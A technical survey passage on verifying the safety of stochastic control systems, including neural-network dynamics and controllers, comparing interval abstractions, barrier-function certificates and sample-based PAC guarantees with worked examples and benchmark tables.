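The two alternatives to plain intervals from Gracia and Lahijanian, overlapping groups of cells and the noise-based model, don't require independent noise. In the noise-based model, which they call a set-valued MDP, the failure update is

Uₖ₊₁(s) = Σ_c P(c) × (largest Uₖ among the cells that piece c can reach from s)

where P(c) is the probability of noise piece c.

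In Gracia and Lahijanian's small example, the noise has five pieces, each with probability 0.2. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 6. Suppose cells 2 and 3 are unsafe. Two pieces can reach each of these cells, so plain intervals allow a probability of 0.4 for each cell, or 0.8 in total. That total counts the second piece twice because it can reach both cells. Only three of the five pieces can reach either cell, so the noise-based model gives 0.6.

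This double counting can get worse with each added variable. A small box of possible next states near a corner of the grid overlaps four cells in two dimensions, eight in three and 16 in four. Plain intervals add the probability of the noise piece to the upper bound of each of these cells.

This may explain the results for a temperature-control problem with two, three and four rooms, where each room's temperature is a state variable. The controller was fixed. The table gives the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability of meeting the specification.

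| Rooms | Cells | Noise pieces | Plain intervals | Overlapping groups | Noise-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 17 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 65 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.021 |

When the number of rooms rose from two to four, the gap grew almost fivefold with plain intervals but only by about 60 per cent with the noise-based model. For four rooms, building and solving the model took 1.9 minutes and 0.20 GB of memory with plain intervals, two and a half hours and 0.83 GB with overlapping groups, and 7.4 minutes and 0.54 GB with the noise-based model.

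The number of noise pieces also grows exponentially. A fifth room would multiply the cells by 12 and the pieces by four, so the noise-based model would need at least 26 GB of memory, close to the 32 GB on the computer used in these experiments. Solving it would take at least five hours on the same single processor thread.

The advantage also shrinks when plain intervals get similar computing time. On the vehicle model with three state variables, the average gap was 0.885 with plain intervals and 0.558 with the noise-based model when both used 37 noise pieces. Plain intervals with 101 pieces reached 0.497 in 13 minutes, while the noise-based model with 65 pieces reached 0.367 in 17 minutes, so the noise-based model was still better, but by a smaller margin.

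### When the dynamics are a neural network

The methods so far assume that the mean next state is easy to bound over a cell. Adams and colleagues bound this mean for systems of the form x′ = f(x) + w, where f is a trained network and w is Gaussian noise. The network f may describe a machine together with its controller, which can itself be a neural network because two networks in sequence form one larger network.

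The method first changes the coordinates so that the noise is independent and has standard deviation one in every direction. At each corner of the start cell, it then evaluates the two linear functions that enclose the network, and their values define a box. The smallest convex region around all the boxes contains every possible next-state mean. Checking only the corners is sound because the bounding functions are linear.

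To bound the transition probabilities, Adams and colleagues usually replace the convex region with a single box around it, so that each coordinate of the mean can vary separately. The landing probability is largest when every coordinate is as close as possible to the centre of the target, and smallest when every coordinate is as far from it as possible. The program can therefore calculate both bounds from a formula, without a search.

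If a cell runs from 0 to 1 and the network's output lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.2, the mean lies between 0 and 0.2 at the left end and between 0.5 and 0.7 at the right end. Over the whole cell, it therefore ranges from 0 to 0.7. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, as in the one-dimensional example, the probability of landing between 1 and 2 is at least 0.023 (when the mean is 0) and at most 0.270 (when the mean is 0.7).

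To keep the number of cells down, the program starts with a coarse partition and splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. It scores each cell's contribution by multiplying the gap between the cell's lower and upper success probabilities by the total width of the transition intervals leading into it. It cuts each chosen cell across the direction that the linear bounds stretch most.

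| State variables | Network | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 | 4 hidden layers of 50 neurons | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

These experiments ran on a laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. The abstract refers to "hundreds of neurons per layer", but the largest layers in the experiments have 100. In the three-variable case, a car overtaking an obstacle, the final partition had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution. The five-variable system was easier than its dimension suggests because three of its variables ranged only from −0.4 to 0.4.

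The guarantee concerns the trained network, not the system that produced its training data.

Mathiesen and colleagues later compared this method with the factored model on a neural network model of a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables and 192,000 cells. Building the abstraction took almost 12 hours with plain intervals and four minutes with the factored model. But solving it took four seconds with plain intervals and nine minutes with the factored model, probably because the plain model contained few transitions.

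Neither plain intervals nor the factored model gave a useful guarantee for most starting states. The average lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ten steps was 0.000 with plain intervals and 0.004 with the factored model. The factored model raised the bound for a cell by at most 0.41. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was above 0.7 for both, so the low figures don't show that the cart is unsafe.

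### Sizes reached in 2025 and 2026

The table lists large examples from recent experiments. Mathiesen and colleagues presented theirs at a 2025 conference.

| Source and system | State variables | Cells | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathiesen and colleagues, linear model | 7 | 2.1 million | 12 processor cores, 200 GB | 3.9 hours |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, cart and pole | 4 | 192,000 | 12 processor cores, 200 GB | 13 minutes |
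| Nazeri and colleagues, robot in the plane | 4 | 810,000 | personal computer, 18 GB | 2.3 hours, without solving |
| Gracia and Lahijanian, four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | one processor thread, 32 GB | 7 minutes |

None of the reported experiments uses a neural controller. In the cart example, the neural network models the motion, and the program computes a rule for switching between two actions. Cauchi and colleagues reported models with more than ten variables in 2019, also with linear dynamics, so seven is not an absolute record.

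For the seven-variable model, the average lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ten steps was 0.952. The factored abstraction took up 2.3 GB. Mathiesen and colleagues calculate that plain intervals would have needed about 70 TB, assuming every bound is stored.

Time is now a tighter limit than memory. The factored model stores far fewer numbers, but each step of the recursion still has to consider every pair of cells. Adding an eighth variable, also divided into eight cells, would multiply the number of pairs by 64. The running time would rise from 3.9 hours to about ten days, while the memory would rise to only about 21 GB. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) develops parallel algorithms for the two parts of worst-case allocation in plain interval models, which are sorting the cells by risk and adding up the probabilities. These algorithms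 speed up each step but don't reduce the number of pairs.

Nazeri and colleagues build their abstraction from samples, so their result holds with 95 per cent confidence. From one starting state, the robot reaches its goal with probability at least 0.87. They used 25,000 samples for each combination of a cell and one of nine actions, about 182 billion simulated moves in total, which is far more than anyone could collect from a real robot.

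A neural controller would add little to the time needed to build these models. For the cart, the program bounded the network for 192,000 cells and two actions in less than four minutes. At that rate, 2.1 million cells with one controller would take about 21 minutes, a small part of the 3.9 hours for the seven-variable model. Keeping the abstraction tight is harder, as the cart's near-zero guarantees show.

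A neural controller can also prevent the program from saving memory by leaving out irrelevant variables. In Nazeri and colleagues' robot, the horizontal motion doesn't depend on the vertical position or speed for a fixed action. Storing bounds only for the variables that matter, which they leave to future work, would take about 335,000 numbers, compared with 1.75 billion for the factored model without sparse storage. A network that takes all four variables as input makes every coordinate depend on all of them. But if it chooses from a short list of actions, as in the aircraft system, the program can keep the small tables for each action and separately record which actions the network might choose in each cell.

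## Certificates without a graph: barrier functions and supermartingales

Graph-based methods track probability from cell to cell, so the computation they require grows with the number of pairs of cells. Barrier methods replace the graph with a single non-negative function B(x) of the state, called a barrier function. B is at least 1 on unsafe states and grows only slowly, on average, as the system moves. The failure probability is at most the value of B at the starting state plus its total average growth over the horizon.

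### The basic theorem

The theorem has three conditions, in which c is a constant that is not negative:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
- E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x

If all three hold, the probability of failure within T steps from x₀ is at most B(x₀) + cT.

The proof uses the exact recursion for the failure probability Vₖ. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most B. Now suppose that Vₖ(x) ≤ B(x) + ck for every state. On an unsafe state, Vₖ₊₁ is 1, which is at most B(x). On a safe state,

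Vₖ₊₁(x) = E[Vₖ(x′)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + ck ≤ B(x) + c(k + 1)

and the bound therefore holds for every horizon.

If c is zero, B never rises on average, and its values along a run form a supermartingale until the run fails. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is also a supermartingale. If the gambler starts with 5 pounds and can't go into debt, the chance of ever holding 100 pounds is at most 5 per cent. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also bounds the probability that a run ever fails by B(x₀), with no time limit. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the inequality's use in safety verification to work by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas in 2007. Under Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, every run eventually fails, so a certificate with c = 0 can only give a bound of 1 or more. A useful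 bound then requires a positive c and a finite horizon.

### The one-dimensional example again

In the one-dimensional example, the closed loop is x′ = x/2 + w, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the safe set runs from −2 to 2. The simplest candidate is B(x) = x²/4, which reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the safe set. The average of x′² is x²/4 + 0.25, so

E[B(x′)] − B(x) = 1/16 − 3x²/16

This is largest at x = 0, which gives c = 0.0625. From x = 1, the two-step bound is 0.25 + 2 × 0.0625 = 0.375.

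A function that stays low in the middle and rises steeply near the edge does better. For B(x) = exp(x² − 4), the standard formula for the average of the exponential of a squared Gaussian variable gives

E[B(x′)] = √2 × exp(x²/2 − 4)

The growth is again largest at x = 0, where it is (√2 − 1)e⁻⁴ = 0.0076. The two-step bound from x = 1 is therefore 0.0498 + 2 × 0.0076 = 0.065.

The table adds a still steeper function and the crudest one possible, which is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

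| Method | B(1) | c | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = x²/4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| B = exp(x² − 4) | 0.0498 | 0.0076 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| B = exp(1.3(x² − 4)) | 0.0202 | 0.0043 | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| B = 1 if unsafe, 0 if safe | 0 | 0.0228 | 0.046 | 0.228 |
| Interval chain with three cells | | | 0.0061 | 0.055 |
| True value | | | 0.0022 | below 0.007 |

The certificates give higher bounds than the graph's 0.0061 for two reasons. First, B must be positive well inside the safe set to rise smoothly to 1 at the edge. With B = exp(x² − 4), the bound from x = 1 is already 0.0498 before the system moves. Second, the theorem adds the constant c at every step, wherever the system is, and c is the largest expected one-step increase in B anywhere in the safe set. From x = 1, the expected value of B falls by 0.0071 in one step, but the bound rises by 0.0076, the increase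 at x = 0.

We can measure the two losses by averaging B exactly over two steps instead of adding c, which gives 0.038 from x = 1. The uniform constant c therefore accounts for about 0.027 of the bound of 0.065, and the shape of B accounts for most of the remaining 0.038.

In return, the certificate needs no cells, transition bounds or worst-case allocation. The horizon enters the formula only as a multiplier, so ten steps take no more work than two, and the same formula covers every starting state. In this example, the gap between the certificate's bound and the graph's also narrows over time. The steepest of the three exponential and quadratic functions gives a bound almost five times the graph's after two steps, but after ten steps its bound is 0.063 and the graph's is 0.055.

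### Two ways of rounding up the same recursion

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier functions and finite abstractions are both relaxations of the exact recursion. An abstraction rounds the result up to a constant on each cell and recomputes those constants at every step, while a barrier function keeps the same function B and adds c to it at every step.

A barrier function can also be constant on cells, so the one-dimensional example allows a direct comparison with the interval chain. Suppose B is 0 on the middle cell M, 0.0314 on the outer cells L and R, and 1 outside. Under worst-case allocation with the interval chain's transition bounds, the average of B grows by at most 0.0063 per step from any safe cell. For starts in M, the probability of leaving the safe cells is therefore at most 0.0127 within two steps and 0.063 within ten. The interval chain gives tighter bounds of 0.0061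 and 0.055 with the same cells and transition bounds, because it updates each cell separately at each step, while the barrier function uses one growth constant for all cells and all steps.

A program can find a good B by minimising the sum of B's largest value on the starting region and c times the horizon. If the dynamics are polynomial, the program can search for B among polynomials and require the expressions that must be nonnegative to be sums of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it can't be negative. This requirement makes the search a convex optimisation problem, and the program doesn't have to divide the state space.

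Laurenti and Lahijanian tried this on the noisy interval, where x′ = x + w, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps. The interval chain with 100 cells gave an upper bound of 0.025 on the failure probability, and the true value is 0.0116.

| Barrier function | Failure bound |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 0.999 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 0.1725 |
| Polynomial of degree 8 | 0.1621 |
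| Polynomial of degree 12 | 0.1614 |
| Polynomial of degree 16 | 0.1614 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.198 |

Raising the polynomial degree above 8 hardly improves the bound. This is partly because the theorem requires the same B and c to bound the failure probability at every horizon. From x = 0.25, about 39 per cent of runs leave the interval within 60 steps, so B(0.25) + 60c must be at least 0.39. Since B can't be negative, B(0.25) + 10c must be at least a sixth of that, or 0.065. No barrier function of this kind can therefore prove a ten-step bound below 0.065, although the true ten-step probability is less than a fifth of that. An interval chain doesn't have this limitation, because its bound converges to the true probability as the cells shrink.

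Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that the two approaches complement each other. An abstraction requires a small linear program for every cell at every step, while a barrier function requires one larger optimization. They warn that both scale badly with the number of state variables, because the number of terms in a polynomial also grows quickly. But for a fixed degree, the number of terms grows far more slowly than the number of cells. For the quadrotor with 12 variables, a polynomial of degree 4 has 1,820 coefficients, compared with 10¹² cells for the coarse grid. It isn't clear whether such a low degree would give a useful bound.

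A neural controller removes much of this advantage because it makes the dynamics non-polynomial, so the optimization problem is no longer convex. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the usual remedies bring back a partition of the safe set.

### Certificates that change with time

The floor disappears if B may change from step to step. Suppose the functions B₀, B₁, …, B_T are all at least 1 on unsafe states and never negative, and each function is at least the average of the one before it:

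Bₖ₊₁(x) ≥ E[Bₖ(x′)] for every safe state x

The failure probability within T steps is then at most B_T(x₀), by the same induction as before. If B₀ is 0 on the safe set and each function equals the average exactly there, B_T(x₀) is the true failure probability.

In the one-dimensional example, let B₀ be 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones. Let B₁ be 1 on unsafe states and 0.0228 × exp((x² − 4)/2) on safe ones. On the safe set, B₁ is at least the one-step failure probability. Averaging B₁ over the next state from x = 1 gives a two-step bound of 0.0055, which is lower than the graph's 0.0061 and does not require dividing the state space into cells.

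Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, develop this idea for reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. Their certificate R(x, k) underestimates the probability of success with k steps left. That probability is 1 on the target and 0 on unsafe states, and a continuous function can't jump between the two. They therefore let R exceed these values by a slack αₖ. A second slack, βₖ, covers states where R is larger than its average one step later. If R is at least γ on the starting region with H steps left, the probability of success is at least

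γ − α_H − (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_H)

The bound adds a separate βₖ for each step, whereas the basic theorem adds the same c every time. An optimizer can make βₖ small at the steps where the polynomials fit well.

For a fixed controller and polynomial dynamics, finding R is again a convex problem, solvable by sum-of-squares programming. Mazouz and colleagues argue that this avoids relying on a single neural certificate, which may need a very large network to cover all time steps at once and is harder to verify as the network grows. For non-polynomial dynamics, they suggest partitioning the state space and bounding the dynamics between simpler functions on each piece. A neural controller would need such bounds, so verifying it would still require a partition, but not a graph of transitions.

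### Training a neural network as the certificate

Another approach is to use a second neural network as the barrier function. This doesn't require polynomial dynamics, but a trained network only approximately satisfies the theorem's conditions, and only at the states used in training. A proof therefore requires a separate check that the conditions hold over the whole state space.

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in a tool called UniQQ. The noise is added to the controller's measurements instead of the motion, so the controller receives x + δ, where δ is random, and the next state is f(x, u(x + δ)). In the version with no time limit, B must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states, and it must not increase on average from a safe state.

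The tool first covers the state space with a grid of points and trains the network B on them by minimising a sum of penalties. One penalty applies if B is negative, another if B is below 1 at an unsafe state, and a third if B exceeds a chosen limit at a starting state. For the condition on the average, the tool samples several noise values at each safe grid point, computes the resulting next states and averages B over them. It adds a penalty if this average is not at least a small margin ζ below the value of B at that point.

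These penalties don't make the bound tight. A function equal to 1 everywhere satisfies the theorem but only shows that the failure probability is at most 1. Zhi and colleagues therefore simulate runs from each starting state on the grid and add a penalty wherever B exceeds the observed failure frequency. The simulations can't make the result unsound, because they only influence which function the training finds.

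The tool then checks the trained network. For the conditions on B itself, it passes intervals through the layers to bound the network's output over whole regions. The condition on the average is harder to check because it involves B, the controller and the dynamics together. The tool checks it only at the grid points, then extends the result to the states in between using Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of distance.

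Suppose every state x lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and write L_B, L_f and L_u for the Lipschitz constants of B, the dynamics and the controller. Moving from the grid point to x can lower B by at most τL_B. It changes the control input by at most τL_u and the next state by at most τL_f(1 + L_u), so it raises the average of B one step later by at most τL_B L_f(1 + L_u). If the average falls at every safe grid point by at least

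ζ = τL_B(1 + L_f(1 + L_u))

then it can't rise at any safe state in between.

The average of B over the noise has no simple formula, even at a single grid point. The tool divides the range of the noise into small cells, bounds B from above for all noise values in each cell, and adds up the bounds. Each bound should be weighted by the probability of its cell. The published formula uses the cell's volume instead, which makes the sum far too low if the noise is confined to a narrow range.

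If any condition fails, the tool adds the states where it failed to the training set, makes the grid finer and trains again. This counterexample loop ends when a network passes every check or the time runs out. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since a different network or a longer run might have succeeded.

The check still needs a grid, and the Lipschitz constants determine how fine the grid must be. For a finite horizon, the margin ζ in effect adds to c at every step. Suppose L_B = 1, L_f = 1 and L_u = 3, so that ζ = 5τ. To add at most 0.01 to the bound over ten steps, ζ must be at most 0.001 and τ at most 0.0002. If each state variable runs from −1 to 1 and the distance is the sum of the differences in the variables, a uniform grid needs 100 million points for two variables and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for four. The tool checks only single points, whereas a graph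 needs bounds for pairs of cells, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. A certificate that falls steeply on average leaves more room for the margin and can pass on a much coarser grid.

### Experiments with neural controllers

Zhi and colleagues tested UniQQ on four systems with neural controllers, using measurement noise drawn uniformly between −r and r in each variable. The systems are a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside (Tora), and a nonlinear benchmark with two state variables (B1). The table gives the time needed to train and check a certificate that sets an upper bound on the failure probability.

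| System | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | No time limit | Finite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4 | 3 layers of 200 neurons | 39 min | 52 min |
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 layers of 200 neurons | 32 min | 34 min |
| Tora | 4 | 2 layers of 200 neurons | 5 min | 7 min |
| B1 | 2 | 2 layers of 100 neurons | 10 min | 13 min |

By comparison, MOSAIC took about 50 minutes to cover seven steps of a pendulum with a smaller controller, although its randomness came from faulty actions. Bounds with no time limit are possible for UniQQ's test systems because their measurement noise is bounded, so a controller may be able to keep them safe forever.

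The tool first tries to prove that failure is impossible. It looks for a function B that is at most 0 on starting states, positive on unsafe states, and never goes from 0 or below to a positive value in one step, whatever the noise. It found no such function for the cart and pole with r = 0.01 or for Tora with r = 0.02, but it succeeded on both when it replaced the one-step condition with a weaker two-step condition. Under this condition, if B is at most 0 at a state and after one step, it must also be at most 0 after the second step.

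Probabilistic certificates also have a two-step version, in which B may rise by up to c in one step if it doesn't rise on average over two. The failure bound becomes 2B(x₀) + c, which is usually looser than the one-step bound, but training and checking took about 25 per cent less time on average.

The paper plots the probability bounds but doesn't tabulate them, and in the plots the certified bounds enclose the simulated frequencies for all four systems. The simulation penalty tightened the lower bounds on the probability of safety by 47.5 per cent on average, according to the experiments section, though the introduction gives this figure as the maximum. The plotted bounds and frequencies are averages over 10,000 random starting states, so they don't show how safe each system is from its worst starting state.

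The theory also does not cover the cart-and-pole result. The controller there chooses between two opposite forces, so its output jumps at the boundary between them. It therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the formula for ζ does not apply. A proof would need to bound how often the noise pushes the measurement across the boundary.

Two of the paper's other theorems need corrections. One, an exponential bound for finite horizons, requires αE[B(x′)] ≤ B(x) + αβ on safe states, for constants α and β. With α = 2 and β = 0, it bounds the probability of failure within T steps by B(x₀)/2ᵀ. This bound halves with each added step, but the probability can't fall as T grows. For example, suppose a system fails at the first step with probability 0.25 and otherwise moves to a safe state that it never leaves. The theorem's conditions all hold if B is 0.5 at the start, 1 at failure and 0 in the safe state.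 The formula then gives 0.25 for one step, which is correct, but 0.125 for two steps, when the true probability is still 0.25. For α above 1, the theorem holds if αβ is also at least α − 1.

The other theorem gives a lower bound on the failure probability, with no time limit. It requires B to be higher on starting states than on unsafe ones, and at most γE[B(x′)] on every safe state, for some γ below 1. No function can satisfy both conditions. The first means that B reaches its highest value on a safe state. Since E[B(x′)] can't exceed that value, the second would require the value to be at most γ times itself. The training penalties in the appendix include the same contradiction. Allowing B to be as high as 1 on unsafe states repairs the theorem, but the published lower bounds on failure would have to be recomputed. The linear bound from the basic theorem and the upper bound on failure with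 no time limit are unaffected.

### Steep certificates and logarithms

Lipschitz constants are a serious obstacle when the required probability of success is high. Cao and colleagues describe the reach-avoid supermartingale, a widely used certificate for reach-avoid problems. Proving success with probability p requires its value V to be at most 1 on starting states and at least 1/(1 − p) outside the safe set. Until the system reaches the target, V must also fall on average by a fixed amount at every step from a state where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

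For p = 0.9999, V has to rise from 1 to 10,000 between the starting region and the edge of the safe set. If these are one unit apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least 9,999. Near the start, V can fall by at most about 1 per step, because it can't go below zero. The margin ζ can't exceed this drop, so the grid spacing has to be less than about 1/10,000 of a unit.

Badings, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2025), cited by Cao and colleagues, use neural certificates in which the network represents the logarithm of V. As V rises from 1 to 10,000, the network's output rises only from 0 to about 9.2. The condition on the average then concerns the ratio of successive values of V, so the same relative error is acceptable whether V is near 1 or near 10,000. The grid can therefore be much coarser.

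### Which conditions work in practice

Cao and colleagues compare several certificates for reach-avoid problems with no time limit. One combines a barrier function with a second function that must fall by a fixed amount, on average, at every step until the system reaches the target. The barrier function bounds the probability of staying safe forever, and that probability is zero when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee for a robot that reliably reaches its goal and only much later drifts out of the safe set.

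Reach-avoid supermartingales don't have this problem, but they assume a region that the system can never leave, whatever the noise. For many systems, no bounded region of this kind exists. Cao and colleagues point out that without one, V may be undefined at the next state, and that the user must then add a condition on states outside the region.

Two other certificates need neither assumption. The simpler one uses a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe set, at most 1 on the target, and at most λE[h(x′)] everywhere else, for some λ slightly below 1. The probability of success from x₀ is then at least h(x₀). Without λ, a run that stayed in the safe set forever without reaching the target could count as a success. The other certificate replaces λ with a second function, which keeps the search convex without fixing λ in advance.

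In tests on four systems with two state variables each, these two certificates were the only ones that solved every problem with at least one of the two search methods, polynomial optimization and neural training. The certificate based on staying safe forever failed at every probability threshold in the first problem. Polynomials also performed better than neural networks. In the first two problems, polynomial optimization found certificates within seconds, while neural training found none. In the third, which has linear dynamics, a polynomial of degree 4 proved a success probability of 0.8 in less than a second. The successful neural runs at that threshold took between 14 and 65 seconds, even though their certificate networks had only 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 hidden neurons.

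Only the fourth problem required a neural certificate, because its dynamics contain a sine. Training succeeded in one to three minutes with both of the more general certificates. None of the four systems has a neural controller (the fourth uses a linear formula), so the comparison doesn't show which certificate would work best for one. Cao and colleagues add that the counterexample loop may never end and that new counterexamples don't always improve the network.

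## Systems whose noise is unknown: guarantees from samples

The barrier conditions of the previous section contain an average over the noise, so checking them requires the noise distribution. But an engineer often has only a simulator or recorded disturbances. A guarantee computed from samples must include a confidence level as well as a failure bound.

### What 10,000 runs without a failure prove

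The simplest approach is to run the system many times from one starting state and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 10,000, the probability of seeing no failures drops to 5 per cent at p = 0.0003. If no run fails, 0.0003 is therefore a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability. In general the limit is about 3/N, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

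The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the shape of the noise. But the limit holds only for the chosen starting state. If the runs start at random points in a cell, the limit holds for the average over the cell.

Suppose the network steers into a wall from a small region that makes up 0.01 per cent of the cell. With probability 0.37, all 10,000 random starts miss this region. The average failure probability over the cell may be only 0.0001, well within the limit, although a start in the region always fails. The gap between the average and the worst case is smaller in smooth systems but doesn't vanish. In the one-dimensional example, the one-step failure probability averages 0.0004 over the cell M and reaches 0.00135 at its ends.

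A guarantee for every state in a cell requires a limit on how fast the failure probability can change between starting states. In the one-dimensional example, moving the start by a distance r changes the failure probability by at most 0.4r. With 400 evenly spaced starting points in M, every state is within 0.0025 of one of them, so using the nearest point's failure probability adds an error of at most 0.001. At 10,000 runs per point, this takes four million runs, and a similar system with two state variables would need about 160,000 points. The constant 0.4 comes from the Gaussian noise model, so the argument doesn't work if the noise is unknown.

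Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply statistical model checking to learned controllers. This method uses random runs to test whether a system meets a requirement with at least a given probability. For example, 299 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. They chose sampling because methods that search the whole state space scale badly with complex neural controllers. They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. Their three test problems are a car that must reach the top of a hill, a two-legged robot that must stay safe, and a magnetic levitation system that must meet a performance target.

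### When the noise model is wrong

Pajic also worked on the LiDAR robot's verification, which takes the opposite approach. Sun and colleagues contrast their "correct by design" bounds with "probably correct" estimates, by which they mean sampling methods for systems in which only the starting state is random. Their own bound is proved for Gaussian noise with a given standard deviation, so it no longer applies to the robot if the real noise is different.

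A modest error in the noise model can invalidate a bound. In the one-dimensional example, the interval chain bounded the two-step failure probability from M by 0.0061, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true standard deviation is 0.6, the failure probability from x = 1 is already 0.0062 after one step. The bound can also fail if the standard deviation is right but the noise is not Gaussian. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 that follows a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian, the one-step failure probability is 0.0065.

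Simulation doesn't reveal an error in the assumed noise distribution if the simulator draws its noise from that same distribution. Even ten thousand simulated runs would agree with a bound that is wrong for the real system. Running the real machine, or simulating it with recorded disturbances, avoids this problem.

Partial knowledge of the noise also helps, but it gives much weaker bounds than the full distribution. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* derives safety conditions from the mean and variance alone, using Cantelli's inequality. For noise with mean zero, the inequality limits the probability of exceeding three standard deviations to 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, compared with 0.00135 for a Gaussian. Like a bound from a fully known distribution, the result needs no confidence level.

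Data-based guarantees require the recorded disturbances to be independent draws from the distribution that the system will later face. Ten thousand wind measurements taken ten times a second cover only 17 minutes of one afternoon, and they are neither independent nor representative of a storm. If the noise distribution later shifts so that the probability of any event changes by at most η, the failure probability rises by at most η per step, whether the original bound came from a formula or from data.

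### Barrier conditions on recorded disturbances

Several recent methods combine barrier functions with recorded disturbances. Their guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence in the data and "approximately" to the small remaining probability of failure.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, study systems of the form x′ = f(x, d). The function f is known and continuous, and the disturbances d are independent draws from an unknown distribution on a bounded set. The data consist of M recorded disturbances d₁, …, d_M. The method looks for a function h with two properties:

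- h(x) ≤ 0 for every unsafe state that the system could reach in one step from a safe one
- h(f(x, dⱼ)) ≥ γh(x) for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance dⱼ

Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Unlike the barrier function B, h is positive on the states to be certified. If h is positive at the current state and the inequality holds for the next disturbance, then h is also positive at the next state, so that state is safe.

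Only the disturbances are sampled, since the inequality must hold at every safe state. Call a disturbance bad if it violates the inequality at even one safe state. None of the recorded disturbances is bad, but a new one might be. Suppose h is a weighted sum of m fixed terms, such as the terms of a polynomial. The scenario approach, a theory of optimization with sampled constraints, then gives a sufficient sample size:

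M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

With this many samples, the probability that a new disturbance is bad is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. If none of the next k disturbances is bad, the system stays in the certified set, so it is safe for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The number of terms m matters because a flexible function can fit the recorded disturbances and still fail on new ones.

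One of the test systems has two state variables, noise between −0.6 and 0.6, and a disc of radius 1 as its safe set. Wu and colleagues found no certificate of degree 4 that covered every possible disturbance. The table shows the results for polynomials of degree 4 with recorded disturbances at 99.9 per cent confidence. The sample sizes follow from the formula with m = 15, the number of terms in such a polynomial.

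| ε | Samples | Share of safe set certified | Five-step safety probability, at least | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 86% | 0.03 | 3.5 s |
| 0.1 | 439 | 69% | 0.59 | 9.6 s |
| 0.05 | 877 | 67% | 0.77 | 29 s |
| 0.01 | 4,382 | 65% | 0.95 | 463 s |

The last row means that, with 99.9 per cent confidence in the data, the system stays safe for five steps with probability at least 0.95 from every certified state. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent takes about 1,400 more samples in the last row. Reducing ε can make the optimization problem much larger, since the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε and each sample adds a constraint.

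The 99.9 per cent confidence means that at most 0.1 per cent of possible datasets, weighted by their probability, lead the program to report a wrong certificate. This differs from the probability that a reported certificate is correct. For example, if a system has no valid certificate but the program reports one for 0.1 per cent of possible datasets, the confidence statement holds even though every certificate reported for that system is wrong.

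The published sample sizes may also be too small for the program that Wu and colleagues solved. To prove the inequality at every safe state, the program optimizes an auxiliary polynomial called a multiplier together with h. As printed, the program uses the same multiplier for all the recorded disturbances, so the multiplier's coefficients are also fitted to the data and should count towards m. A multiplier of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, which would raise the requirement in the last row from 4,382 samples to about 17,600. The original count would be correct if each disturbance had its own multiplier.

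### Averages instead of worst samples

Requiring the inequality to hold for every recorded disturbance gives rare disturbances as much weight as typical ones. On a jet engine model with strong noise, this approach certified no states, even for ε = 0.99. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried the ordinary barrier condition, which lets B grow by at most a constant on average. They replaced the unknown average with the sample average plus a safety margin τ.

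For the jet engine, this gave a growth constant of 0.048, compared with 0.038 when the distribution was known. The difference is the margin τ = 0.01, which is added at each step and so would add 0.1 to the failure bound over ten steps.

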